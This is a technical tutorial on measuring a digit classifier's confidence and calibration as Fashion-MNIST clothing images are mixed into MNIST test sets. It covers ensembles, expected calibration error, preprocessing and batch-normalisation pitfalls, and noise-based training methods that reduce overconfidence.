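# Testing a digit classifier's confidence by mixing in growing shares of clothing images

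## What the test does and the ideas behind it

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to one. The class with the largest probability is the network's prediction, and that probability is its *confidence*. A network that classifies handwritten digits has ten classes, so its confidence cannot fall below 0.1, because ten numbers that add up to one cannot all be smaller than 0.1.

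People use a classifier's confidence to decide when to rely on its answer and when to check the picture themselves. Confidence is most likely to mislead them on pictures unlike the training data. A digit network has no output for "this is not a digit", so it returns a digit even for a photograph of a sandal. Since that answer is always wrong, the network's confidence in it should be low. One way to check this is to mix pictures of clothing into a set of digits, raise the share of clothing step by step, and compare the network's accuracy with its confidence at each step.

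### The experiment

Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) ran such a check in an appendix to *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*. They trained networks on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on a mixture of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They raised the share of clothing images "until the confidence of the classifier falls to the desired level" and plotted accuracy against confidence.

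Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) designed *Fashion-MNIST* as a drop-in replacement for MNIST, so a digit network can take its clothing images as input without any conversion. Each collection has 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The MNIST classes are the digits 0 to 9. The Fashion-MNIST classes are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots, with 7,000 images of each. Xiao and colleagues took product photographs from the online retailer Zalando, shrank them, and inverted the brightness so that a light garment appears on a dark background, much like a white pen stroke in MNIST.

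The networks were small, with three layers of 200, 200 and 10 units. The last layer applied a softmax, which turns ten raw scores into ten probabilities. Schut and colleagues trained on batches of 128 images for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). They compared a single network with *deep ensembles*, groups of 5 to 50 networks that start from different random weights and train separately. For each image, the ensemble averages its members' probabilities for each class, and its confidence is the largest of the ten averages. The researchers repeated everything with 10 random seeds and plotted the mean as a line with a 95% band around it.

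The ensembles' lines lie above the single network's line. Schut and colleagues count this in the ensembles' favour, since in their graph "a higher line is better". They give no numerical values for the test in the text, so the size of the advantage has to be read from the graph. The only accuracy figure they give for these classifiers is 98.5%, on ordinary MNIST test images with no clothing mixed in.

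The direction of the result is expected, given how averaging works. As Google PAIR, a research group at Google, points out, nothing in training constrains what a network does far from its training data. Separately trained networks therefore make different confident mistakes. Suppose one network gives a handbag 0.95 for "0" and 0.01 for "8", and another gives it 0.01 for "0" and 0.95 for "8". Their average is 0.48 for each digit, so the ensemble is about half as confident as either member. On a clearly written 7, both networks put nearly all their probability on "7", and averaging barely changes the confidence. An ensemble's confidence on an image cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and the two are equal only when the members share a top class.

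Lower confidence on clothing then raises the line. If an ensemble gives clothing low probabilities, a modest amount of clothing lowers its overall confidence to, say, 0.7. A network that is nearly as confident on handbags as on digits reaches 0.7 only with far more clothing. When both reach 0.7, the ensemble's test set therefore has more digits than the network's, and digits are the images it can classify correctly.

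### Why a paper about explanations needed it

The appendix supports a paper on a different subject. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. For a house that the classifier puts in the "unlikely to sell at this price" class, the explanation might be the same house with better furnishings. For an image of a 9, it might be the same image with a few pixels altered so that the network reads a 4. Schut and colleagues want the altered image to look like a real 4, and they express "realistic" as a probability: the altered image x should be likely among the training images of the target class y. Bayes' rule gives

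p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

where the first factor on the right is the probability that the image belongs to the target class. They take this factor directly from the classifier's softmax output. For the second factor, how likely the image is at all, they rely on the classifier's uncertainty, which should grow as an image moves away from the training data.

The search changes one pixel at a time, choosing the pixel with the most influence on the target class, and stops when the ensemble's probability for that class reaches 0.99. The method therefore depends on that probability being accurate. If the network readily assigns 0.99 to images that resemble no digit, the search can stop at a meaningless scatter of pixels, and the "explanation" is then just an adversarial example, an input altered to fool the network. This risk is the reason for the appendix, which opens by explaining that calibration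 matters because the method assumes the classifier outputs p(y | x).

The mixing test gives some support for that assumption, but the support is fairly weak. A classifier that behaves well on clothing may not behave well on the partly edited digits that the search visits, because the two kinds of image are rather different. The test also measures averages over thousands of images, while the search depends on the probability for one image at a time.

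### What the description leaves open

Schut and colleagues describe the test in only a few sentences, so anyone repeating it has to guess at some details. The biggest gap is what they mean by "the confidence of the classifier". The network has a separate confidence for each image, so the phrase must refer to some summary of the thousands of images in the test set. It probably refers to *mean confidence*, the average over the whole set, which falls as clothing is added if the network is less confident on clothing than on digits. It could also refer to a confidence cut-off, because Schut and colleagues call their experiment similar to one by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, which mixed digits with letters and kept only the predictions above a cut-off. This reading fits the wording much less well,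 because an experimenter sets the cut-off by hand and adding clothing doesn't lower it.

A second gap is how the test scores clothing. Presumably every prediction on clothing counts as an error, since a sandal is not a digit, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expect only wrong predictions on their letters. But Fashion-MNIST stores its classes as the numbers 0 to 9, in the same file format as MNIST, and trousers are class 1. A program that compares predictions with stored labels would therefore mark trousers as correct whenever the network classifies them as a "1". If predictions had no relation to the clothing labels, the program would mark about a tenth of the clothing as correct by accident.

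The description also omits how many images the mixed set contains and whether clothing images replace digits or are added to them. It is unclear whether the networks in this test had adversarial training, an optional step in which the network also learns from deliberately perturbed images.

Key's instructions for the authors' public code repository, *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Minimizing Uncertainty*, don't settle these points. They include commands for training ensembles of 50 networks, with and without adversarial training, and for generating and scoring explanations, but none for the mixing test. They also set training to 100 epochs, but the paper's appendix says 50, so the networks may also differ from those behind the published graph.

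The natural reading is that "confidence" refers to mean confidence over the whole mixed set, and that every prediction on clothing counts as wrong. The experimenter picks a *target confidence*, t, and raises the *share* of clothing, π, until mean confidence drops to t. Plotting accuracy against mean confidence as the share changes gives a *sweep curve*, which is a straight line because both quantities are weighted averages of their values on digits and on clothing. This interpretation fits the published wording, but someone who follows it carefully could still get a different graph from the original.

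### Confidence and calibration on ten images

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, at every level of confidence. For example, out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). If only four of ten predictions at 0.7 are correct, rather than seven, the model is miscalibrated at that level (Pavlovic, *Understanding Model Calibration*, 2025).

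Real predictions rarely all have the same confidence. The made-up set below has seven images of digits and three of clothing, and the network classifies every digit correctly.

| Image | Prediction | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| digit 1 | 1 | 0.99 | yes |
| digit 7 | 7 | 0.98 | yes |
| digit 0 | 0 | 0.97 | yes |
| digit 3 | 3 | 0.96 | yes |
| digit 6 | 6 | 0.95 | yes |
| trousers | 1 | 0.91 | no |
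| digit 9 | 9 | 0.70 | yes |
| digit 5 | 5 | 0.62 | yes |
| bag | 0 | 0.58 | no |
| ankle boot | 2 | 0.46 | no |

The ten confidences add up to 8.12, so mean confidence is 0.812. Accuracy is 7 out of 10, or 0.7. The *confidence gap* is mean confidence minus accuracy on the same images, here 0.812 − 0.7 = 0.112. A positive gap means the network is overconfident on this set, and a negative gap means it is underconfident.

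The gap is easy to compute, but errors in opposite directions cancel inside it. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) limits the cancelling by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (images in bin ÷ all images) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

With bins 0.2 wide, the top bin holds six images with mean confidence 0.96 and accuracy 5/6, a difference of about 0.127. The bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds the 9 and the 5, with mean confidence 0.66 and accuracy 1, so the network is underconfident there by 0.34. The bin from 0.4 to 0.6 holds the bag and the boot, with mean confidence 0.52 and accuracy 0, a difference of 0.52. Weighting the differences by each bin's share of the images gives 0.076 + 0.068 + 0.104 = 0.248, more than twice the confidence gap. The confidence gap is smaller because the network's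 underconfidence on the two digits partly cancels its overconfidence on the clothing.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin from 0 to 1, the same ten images would give an ECE of 0.112, the size of the gap. ECE can also be zero when the confidences are useless. Pavlovic describes a model that labels every picture "cat" with confidence 0.7, on a dataset where seven pictures in ten are cats, which gives an ECE of zero. Similarly, if a network read all seven digits here correctly and gave all ten images a confidence of 0.7, the gap and the ECE would both be zero, but its confidence would not help distinguish a boot from a 5. A mixing test can miss this problem because it tracks an average.

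Calibration also depends on the images as much as on the network. Without the three clothing images in the table, mean confidence on the remaining seven digits is 0.881 with perfect accuracy, a gap of −0.119. The same network with the same outputs is therefore underconfident on digits alone and overconfident on the mixture. Guo and colleagues formally define calibration over a particular distribution of images and labels. When they correct miscalibrated networks, they assume that the training, validation and test images all come from one distribution, an assumption the mixing test deliberately breaks.

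### Changed digits and images that are not digits

*Dataset shift* is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is later given. It covers two situations that call for different behaviour. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when digits are rotated, blurred, or written in thicker ink. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays fixed, so a rotated 4 is still a 4. In semantic shift, the images belong to new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines this strictly, requiring that the training and test data have no labels in common.

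One of the network's ten outputs is correct for a rotated 4, and a good network should find it, perhaps with slightly less confidence than usual, but no output is correct for a sandal. *COOkeD* (2025) concludes that a system should keep classifying altered images of known classes and flag images of new ones.

Terminology varies between papers. The 2025 survey applies the term *out-of-distribution* (OOD) to both situations, while *COOkeD* counts a changed image of a known class as *in-distribution*. The choice hardly matters for the mixing test because digits and clothing are so different. The MNIST digits are in-distribution because they come from the same source as the training data, and the clothing images are out-of-distribution under either usage.

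Clothing images differ from digits in both category and appearance, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as two separate axes. A pullover belongs to no digit class, and it appears as a broad filled shape, whereas a digit is a thin stroke. This makes clothing comparatively easy to detect. *COOkeD* notes that OOD images with a large change of appearance are easier to distinguish than those where only the class is new. Researchers still pair digits with clothing, and *GEM-FI* (2026) includes this among four benchmark pairs, along with a harder one that sets MNIST against KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters.

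An ensemble can be good at detecting unfamiliar images and still be too confident when it classifies them. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) reports results for a deep ensemble trained on MNIST and tested on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The ensemble's detection score (AUROC, roughly the chance that it ranks a random Omniglot character as less familiar than a random digit) was 0.997, close to perfect. Its Brier score on those characters, which measures the squared error of its probabilities and is better when lower, was 0.38. A rival method had a clearly worse detection score of 0.92 but a Brier score of 0.02. The paper attributes the ensemble's poor Brier score to overconfidence on data unlike its training data. In the mixing test, an ensemble's line can therefore sit well above a single network's even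 if the ensemble is still far too confident about images that are not digits.

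## Building the mixed test set

The mixing test needs a trained digit network, two public datasets and a short program. The experimenter sets digits aside, loads the clothing images, preprocesses both sets identically, decides how to score clothing images, chooses how to raise their share, fixes the random seeds, and saves the network's output for every image. Mistakes in several of these steps can occur without an error message, and some still produce a plausible graph.

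### Digits and clothing the network has not seen

The digits must be ones the network did not train on, because networks are usually more accurate and more confident on their own training images. MNIST's 10,000 test images meet this requirement. Any images used for choosing settings, such as when to stop training, should come from the 60,000 training images. For example, *A Constrained Kuramoto Gradient-Flow System Can Perform High-Accuracy Finite-Time Inference* (2026) trains on 50,000 of those images, selects a network with the other 10,000, and uses the test set only after the network is fixed.

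An experimenter who needs only some of the test digits should draw them at random, because the two halves of the file differ in difficulty. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, describe the first 5,000 as cleaner and easier. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the digits to their writers and found the reverse. High-school students wrote the first 5,001, and 48 Census Bureau employees wrote the other 4,999, which are very clean and cause few of the errors. The tracing is the better evidence, so a program that always takes the first few thousand digits tests the network on the harder half, and the network's accuracy comes out too low for reasons unrelated to clothing.

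All 70,000 clothing images are available for the test, including the 60,000 in the training file, because the digit network has seen none of them. Xiao and colleagues filled the training file by random selection within each class, so its garments should be no easier or harder than those in the test file. They also describe the files as sorted by label. If so, the first 1,000 test images would all be T-shirts, so it is worth shuffling the images before taking a subset. The program should replace every clothing label with a value such as −1, so that no garment's label can match a digit prediction.

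The clothing images should not be used to tune the network. If the experimenter tries several ensemble sizes or training lengths and keeps the one with the lowest confidence on clothing, the test will overstate how well the network handles unfamiliar images. This bias can't be seen in the graph. The usual sign is that the network does well on Fashion-MNIST but much worse on some other unfamiliar dataset. Tuning on one half of the clothing and testing on the other helps only a little, because the settings are still chosen to suit clothing, and the result no longer shows how the network treats kinds of images it wasn't prepared for.

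### The same preprocessing for both datasets

Both datasets store brightness as whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Schut and colleagues scaled their inputs to run from 0 to 1. Many programs also *normalise* the images by subtracting the average brightness of the training set and dividing by its standard deviation.

*A Constrained Kuramoto Gradient-Flow System Can Perform High-Accuracy Finite-Time Inference* reports a mean brightness of 0.131 for MNIST and 0.286 for Fashion-MNIST on a 0-to-1 scale, with standard deviations of 0.308 and 0.353. The clothing images are more than twice as bright on average, partly because a digit fits inside a box of 20 by 20 pixels, while the longest side of a garment spans all 28 pixels of the image.

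The test should keep the extra brightness of the clothing images, because it is part of what makes them unfamiliar to a digit network. A network in use has no way to identify a sandal beforehand, so it has to process the sandal as it would a digit. Normalising clothing with its own mean and standard deviation removes the difference in average brightness but adds a new difference that was not in the pictures. A black background pixel becomes about −0.4 with MNIST's constants and about −0.8 with Fashion-MNIST's, so the blank corners of every clothing image would hold a value that no pixel had during training. It is hard to predict whether this raises or lowers the network's confidence.

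Printing the minimum, maximum and mean of each dataset after preprocessing will reveal the fault. The two datasets should have the same minimum and maximum but different means. On the 0-to-1 scale, the mean should be about 0.13 for the digits and 0.29 for the clothing. After normalising both with MNIST's constants, the means should be about 0 and 0.5. If both means are close to 0, the program has normalised each dataset with its own statistics.

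Copying normalisation constants from other Fashion-MNIST code is risky because conventions vary. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) normalises Fashion-MNIST with a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081. It describes these as commonly used values for that dataset, but they are MNIST's values, which happen to be the right ones for a mixing test. The Kuramoto paper uses a scaling constant of 44.585 for the Fashion-MNIST test images and 45.662 for the training images. Using a separate constant for the test images does no harm in a study that keeps MNIST and Fashion-MNIST apart, but it would be a mistake here.

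A second fault is using the wrong pixel scale. *Image Classification Data*, a page of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the torchvision library stores Fashion-MNIST as raw 8-bit numbers and converts them to the 0-to-1 scale only when a program reads images through the dataset's transform. A program that reads the stored array directly gets values up to 255. In a network like the one in the original test, inputs 255 times too large produce raw scores that are larger by roughly the same factor, and the softmax turns widely spaced scores into a confidence near 1. Mean confidence on clothing is then close to 1, so adding clothing hardly lowers the overall mean. Dividing by 255 twice makes every garment almost black, and the network gives nearly the same prediction, with nearly the same confidence, for all of them.

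### How to score a garment

The ten images in the previous section show how much the scoring rule matters. The network classified all seven digits correctly, and its confidence was 0.91 on the trousers, 0.58 on the bag and 0.46 on the ankle boot.

If every answer on clothing counts as wrong, accuracy is 7 out of 10. Accuracy under this rule is how often someone who relied on every answer would be right. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Raz and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule to test an alarm for changes in the data a classifier receives. It counts any answer a digit classifier gives for a picture of a cat as a misclassification.

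Another rule lets the network decline to answer and counts a rejected garment as a success. With a cut-off of 0.6, the network rejects the bag and the boot but accepts the trousers, so accuracy is 9 out of 10. This accuracy depends on both the network and the cut-off. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, choose their cut-off so that 95% of held-out images from familiar classes pass, without using the unfamiliar images. They then report the results for familiar and unfamiliar images separately. Combining them into one accuracy and plotting it against mean confidence would be confusing, because a rejected boot counts as a correct answer with a confidence of 0.46, and making the network less confident on boots would raise its accuracy.

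The experimenter can also leave clothing out of the accuracy, which gives 7 out of 7. This accuracy only measures how well the network classifies digits. A fixed network classifies each digit the same way whatever the share of clothing in the test set, so the sweep curve is a horizontal line. It would also be wrong to compare this accuracy of 1 with the mean confidence of 0.812 on all ten images. The network would look underconfident by 0.188 only because the two averages cover different images.

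Leaving unfamiliar images out makes more sense when the network changes during the test. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (2026) examines methods that keep updating a network on the images it receives, some of which belong to unknown classes. Because unfamiliar images can then affect how well the network classifies familiar ones, it is informative to measure accuracy separately for each group.

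The sweep curve should use the first rule, with accuracy on the digits alone reported beside it. The experimenter should choose the rule before seeing any results, since the choice moves accuracy from 0.7 to 1 on these ten images.

### Three ways to raise the share

The most obvious method is to keep all the digits and add clothing. With D digits and n garments, the share is π = n / (D + n), so reaching a given share takes

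n = D × π / (1 − π)

garments. Adding all 10,000 test garments to the 10,000 test digits therefore gets no further than 50%. Beyond that, the number needed climbs quickly.

| Share of clothing | Clothing to add to 10,000 digits | Clothing and digits in a set of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,111 | 1,000 and 9,000 |
| 25% | 3,333 | 2,500 and 7,500 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 and 5,000 |
| 56.67% | about 13,080 | about 5,670 and 4,330 |
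| 75% | 30,000 | 7,500 and 2,500 |
| 87.5% | 70,000 | 8,750 and 1,250 |
| 90% | 90,000 | 9,000 and 1,000 |

A share of 56.67% needs about 3,080 garments from Fashion-MNIST's training file in addition to the whole test file. Rounding the share to 57% before calculating would give a total of 13,256 garments, almost 180 too many. Using every garment in both files gives 87.5%, the highest share this method can reach with 10,000 digits.

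The second method keeps the total fixed and replaces digits with clothing. It can reach any share up to 100% with the test files alone, but at 90% clothing only 1,000 digits are left. If the network's true accuracy on digits is 98.5%, testing on 1,000 digits measures it to within about 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.24 for the full 10,000. Removing digits at random can also change their mix, leaving more 1s and fewer 8s, for instance. Ackerman and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original proportion of each class in the unchanged part of the data.

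The third method doesn't build a mixed set at all. The experimenter runs the network once on all the digits and once on all the clothing, and then calculates the averages for any share:

mean confidence = (1 − π) × mean confidence on digits + π × mean confidence on clothing

accuracy = (1 − π) × accuracy on digits

The second formula has no clothing term because every answer on clothing counts as wrong. In the ten-image example, mean confidence is 0.881 on the digits and 0.65 on the clothing. At a share of 0.3, the confidence formula gives 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.812, which matches the mean of the ten individual confidences. At a share of 0.5, the two formulas give a mean confidence of 0.766 and an accuracy of 0.5, without requiring four more clothing images.

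Reweighting is exact because the average of a mixed set is the sum over its digits plus the sum over its clothing, divided by the number of images. Averaging the results of thousands of random mixed sets at the same share would give nearly the same values, but any single draw would differ slightly. If confidence on clothing has a standard deviation of 0.2, drawing 5,670 of the 10,000 test garments shifts the mean confidence of a 10,000-image set by about 0.001, which is too small to see on most graphs. In a mixed set of only 200 images, the shift is about 0.01. With the full datasets, reweighting is therefore useful mainly because it is simple and works for every share, and the gain in precision is minor.

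The same idea works for expected calibration error if the experimenter weights each digit by (1 − π) / 10,000 and each garment by π / 10,000 before sorting the images into bins. Averaging the separate errors for digits and clothing would give the wrong answer, because overconfidence on clothing and underconfidence on digits can cancel within a bin.

Real draws are necessary for some tests, such as Ackerman and colleagues' test of an alarm that compares the confidences in a limited window of new data with those in a baseline set. Whether the alarm goes off depends partly on which images are in the window, so they repeat the test at least 50 times for each share and count the alarm as consistent if it goes off at least half the time. The sweep curve uses only averages, so it doesn't require repeated draws.

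### Batch normalisation

Reweighting is only valid if the network's output for an image does not depend on the other images in the test. The networks in the original experiment can break this condition, because Schut and colleagues placed *batch normalisation* after both hidden layers. This operation subtracts a mean from each unit's output and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, both values come from the current batch of images. At test time, the network should use fixed values that it accumulated during training. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* that this makes each prediction independent of the rest of the batch.

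In PyTorch, the library that Schut and colleagues used, a network stays in training mode until the program switches it to evaluation mode. If the programmer forgets the switch, the network's confidence on a handbag image depends on the other images in its batch. In a mixed batch, the clothing also changes the mean and standard deviation used to normalize the digits. Accuracy on digits then varies with the share of clothing, and the sweep curve bends where it should be straight. The results also change with the batch size and the order of the images.

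These signs disappear when digits and clothing go through the network in separate batches, as they naturally do in the reweighting method. The formula gives a straight line for any inputs, so the graph looks normal even if the confidence on clothing is wrong.

The error can be large, and a check on familiar images may not reveal it. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, trained a model on Fashion-MNIST to score how likely an image is, with lower scores for more likely images. Switching from evaluation mode to training mode raised the average score from 2.92 to 2.94 on clothing and from 1.74 to 9.47 on MNIST digits, which were the unfamiliar images in that experiment. Their model was not a classifier, so the size of the change does not carry over to confidence, but a digit classifier might well give normal results on digits and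 very different ones on clothing.

The fault can also make a network look better than it is. *DisCoPatch* (2025) describes a detector that separates familiar from unfamiliar images well when it uses the current batch's statistics and each batch contains only one kind of image. In evaluation mode, the same detector fails to separate them reliably. A digit network tested on batches containing only clothing could gain a similar advantage, which it would lose if images arrived one at a time.

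Some researchers recompute the batch statistics on purpose. Nado and colleagues found that doing so improved both accuracy and calibration on artificially corrupted photographs, and that batches of 100 images were enough. On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, a single network's expected calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.065, but its accuracy also dropped, from 62.0% to 58.3%. A network that recomputes its statistics is effectively a different classifier, so it needs its own curve, measured on real mixed batches.

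A quick, direct check is to run one garment through the network in a batch of digits, then in a batch of other garments, and compare the ten probabilities. They should be identical apart from tiny rounding differences. Every network in an ensemble needs this check, since one left in training mode among 50 barely changes the average. If the check fails, the experimenter should reload the saved networks before rerunning the test, because in PyTorch a pass in training mode updates the stored means and standard deviations.

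### Seeds and records

Random seeds control the network's starting weights, the order of the training images and, if the experimenter draws the mixed sets at random, the choice of test images. The first two matter most, because separately trained networks can differ considerably in their confidence on clothing. Repeating the test with 10 seeds, as Schut and colleagues did, takes 500 networks if the ensembles are independent and have 50 members each. Assembling the ensembles from a smaller shared pool takes less computation, but the ensembles then share members, which makes the spread between them too small.

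Every network and ensemble should receive the same test images, because this makes small differences in error rate easier to detect. Yadav and Bottou show that an error rate of 1% measured on 10,000 digits is uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points, but when two classifiers are tested on the same digits, a difference of 0.04 points, or four images, can be enough to tell which is worse.

The ten probabilities from each network for each image are the most useful data to save, along with the image's dataset and position in the file. They let the experimenter calculate the result for any share, scoring rule or ensemble size without running a network again. For 20,000 images and 50 networks, the probabilities come to 10 million numbers, or about 40 megabytes. The record should also include the normalisation constants, the seeds and the exact numbers of digits and garments.

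## Measuring confidence on digits and on clothing separately

Before mixing any images, the experimenter should measure the network's mean confidence on digits, its accuracy on digits, and its mean confidence on clothing. If every answer on clothing counts as wrong, these three numbers determine the sweep curve, because they are the only measurements the reweighting formulas use.

Of the three numbers, mean confidence on clothing varies most between networks. Most well-trained networks classify about 99% of MNIST digits correctly with a mean confidence of about 0.99, but published figures for clothing range from 0.2 to more than 0.6. Sampling error explains very little of that range. Confidence lies between 0.1 and 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.45, and the mean over 10,000 clothing images has a standard error of at most 0.0045. Differences in training explain far more of the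 range, which is a reason to measure all three numbers for every seed and report the spread.

### An ordinary digit network

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports mean confidence on digits and on clothing for LeNet, a small convolutional network. After ordinary training on MNIST, LeNet's mean confidence on the test digits was 0.991, and it misread 0.51% of them. Its mean confidence was 0.654 on the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST, 0.821 on handwritten letters, and 0.492 on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

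This order is plausible because letters consist of pen strokes, and an O or an I can be nearly identical to a digit, while a photograph fills the frame and doesn't look like handwriting. A network's confidence on clothing therefore doesn't show how confident it is on unfamiliar images in general. These figures may be lower than those of many other networks, because Hein and colleagues trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence on its own.

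Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, trained an ordinary LeNet on MNIST and got similar results. Its error was 0.67%, and its mean confidence in its chosen digit was 0.995 on digit images and 0.588 on clothing images.

### Why confidence on clothing stays high

The softmax must divide a total probability of one among ten digits, whatever the picture shows. It does this by comparing the ten raw scores. If one score leads the other nine by d, and those nine are equal, the network's confidence is

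e^d / (e^d + 9)

When all ten digits have the same score, confidence is 0.1. If one digit leads the other nine by 3, confidence rises to 0.69, and a lead of 7 raises it to 0.99. To be unsure about a handbag, the network must give all ten digits nearly the same score. Ordinary training doesn't teach it to do this, because every training image is a digit and the network does best when it scores one class much higher than the rest.

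Training also tends to keep increasing the overall size of the score vector, as Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and it keeps falling after the network has the right answer. If the correct digit's score is 3 higher than each of the others, the loss is 0.37. Doubling every score leaves the prediction unchanged, but the lead becomes 6, confidence rises to 0.98 and the loss drops to 0.02. The weights that produce larger leads on digits also process clothing, so they can produce larger leads there too.

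The softmax also discards information that might have helped distinguish clothing from digits. Adding the same amount to all ten scores doesn't change the probabilities. A network could give a clear 3 a top score of 12 with the others at 5, and a handbag a top score of 7 with the others at 0, and its confidence would be 0.99 on both.

The raw scores are not a dependable substitute, though. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares the largest raw score with softmax entropy, a measure of how evenly the ten probabilities are spread, as ways to separate digits from clothing. The raw score had a higher AUROC with 5,000 training digits (0.83 against 0.79) but a lower one with 1,000 (0.61 against 0.68).

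In *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yeh and Yang (2025) examined which connections in a digit network an image activates most strongly, and how much this pattern varies when they redraw the network's weights. A statistical test on that variation distinguished a set of garments from a set of digits (p = 0.001) but found no significant difference between two sets of digits (p = 0.946). The test compares whole sets of images, so it cannot replace a confidence for each garment, but the result suggests that the network's hidden layers respond differently to clothing.

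### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a large class of networks, those built from ReLU units, becomes almost certain on some inputs far from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Networks built from these units are *piecewise linear*, meaning they divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Convolutions and the usual pooling operations preserve this property.

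The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights within any region. Under this assumption, for almost every input image, if we multiply every pixel by a number α, the network's confidence tends to 1 as α grows without limit.

The proof follows αx along a straight line as α grows. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the line cannot leave a region and later return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. In that final region the score for class k is

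α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k holds the weights for that class and a_k is its constant. For almost every x, one class has a larger v_k · x than all the others. Call it class m. The network's confidence in m is

1 / (1 + sum over k ≠ m of e^(α (v_k − v_m) · x + a_k − a_m))

Every (v_k − v_m) · x is negative, so each term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, and the confidence approaches 1. If the score for class m exceeds each of the other nine by α, for example, confidence is 0.23 at α = 1, 0.69 at α = 3 and 0.99 at α = 7. If the network is recalibrated by dividing its scores by a fixed number, it still reaches the same confidence, but at a larger α.

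This architecture produces high confidence far from the training images, but some other classifiers do not. In a radial basis function network, each training image contributes to the scores by an amount that shrinks with distance. Far from all the training images, the ten scores are all close to zero, and Hein and colleagues prove that each probability then approaches 0.1.

The theorem does not directly apply to clothing images. Fashion-MNIST pixel values lie between 0 and 1, like those of the digits, whereas a large α gives values far above 1, which no valid image contains. The theorem also concerns inputs far along a line of increasing brightness, while a sandal is unfamiliar mainly because of its shape. The theorem therefore cannot predict the figure of 0.654 or which garments will get high confidence.

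A related experiment shows that valid images can have the same problem. Hein and colleagues looked for the smallest α at which the ordinary MNIST network reached 99.9% confidence on images of random noise. The median was 1.5. They then moved the brightened images back into the valid range, and the network's confidence was still above 95% on 98.7% of them.

### Training on noise

Ordinary training includes no images for which equal scores are the right output, so Hein and colleagues added some. In their first method, *confidence enhancing data augmentation* (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of digits, with the usual loss. The other half consists of noise, for which the loss is the logarithm of the largest class probability. This loss is lowest when all ten probabilities are 0.1.

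Half the noise images are training digits with their pixels shuffled, and the other half have every pixel drawn at random. All of them were then blurred, and their contrast was stretched back to the full range. Blurring creates patches of light and dark, so the images have more structure than plain static.

A network might learn to give low confidence on these particular noise images but still give high confidence on slightly different ones. The second method, *adversarial confidence enhanced training* (ACET), addresses this by searching around each noise image for the version on which the network's confidence is highest. The search takes 40 small steps and can change each pixel by at most 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Training then lowers the network's confidence on the image the search finds.

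| | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on digits | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% |
| Mean confidence on digits | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Mean confidence on clothing | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| Mean confidence on letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Mean confidence on greyscale photographs | 0.492 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Mean confidence on blurred noise | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Neither method used clothing in training, so the drop in confidence on clothing from 0.654 to 0.239 shows that low confidence on noise carried over to another kind of image. It carried over almost completely to photographs but hardly at all to letters, probably because letters share strokes with digits, on which the network still has to be confident.

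Hein and colleagues describe the differences in error as almost nothing. The CEDA network made 23 more mistakes than the ordinary one on 10,000 digits, a small increase but a noticeable one at this level of accuracy.

### Averaging networks that disagree

In the earlier handbag example, averaging two networks that disagreed roughly halved their confidence. If three networks each give 0.95 to a different digit and split the remaining 0.05 equally among the other nine, each favoured digit averages (0.95 + 0.0056 + 0.0056) / 3, or about 0.32. If all three favour the same digit, its average stays at 0.95.

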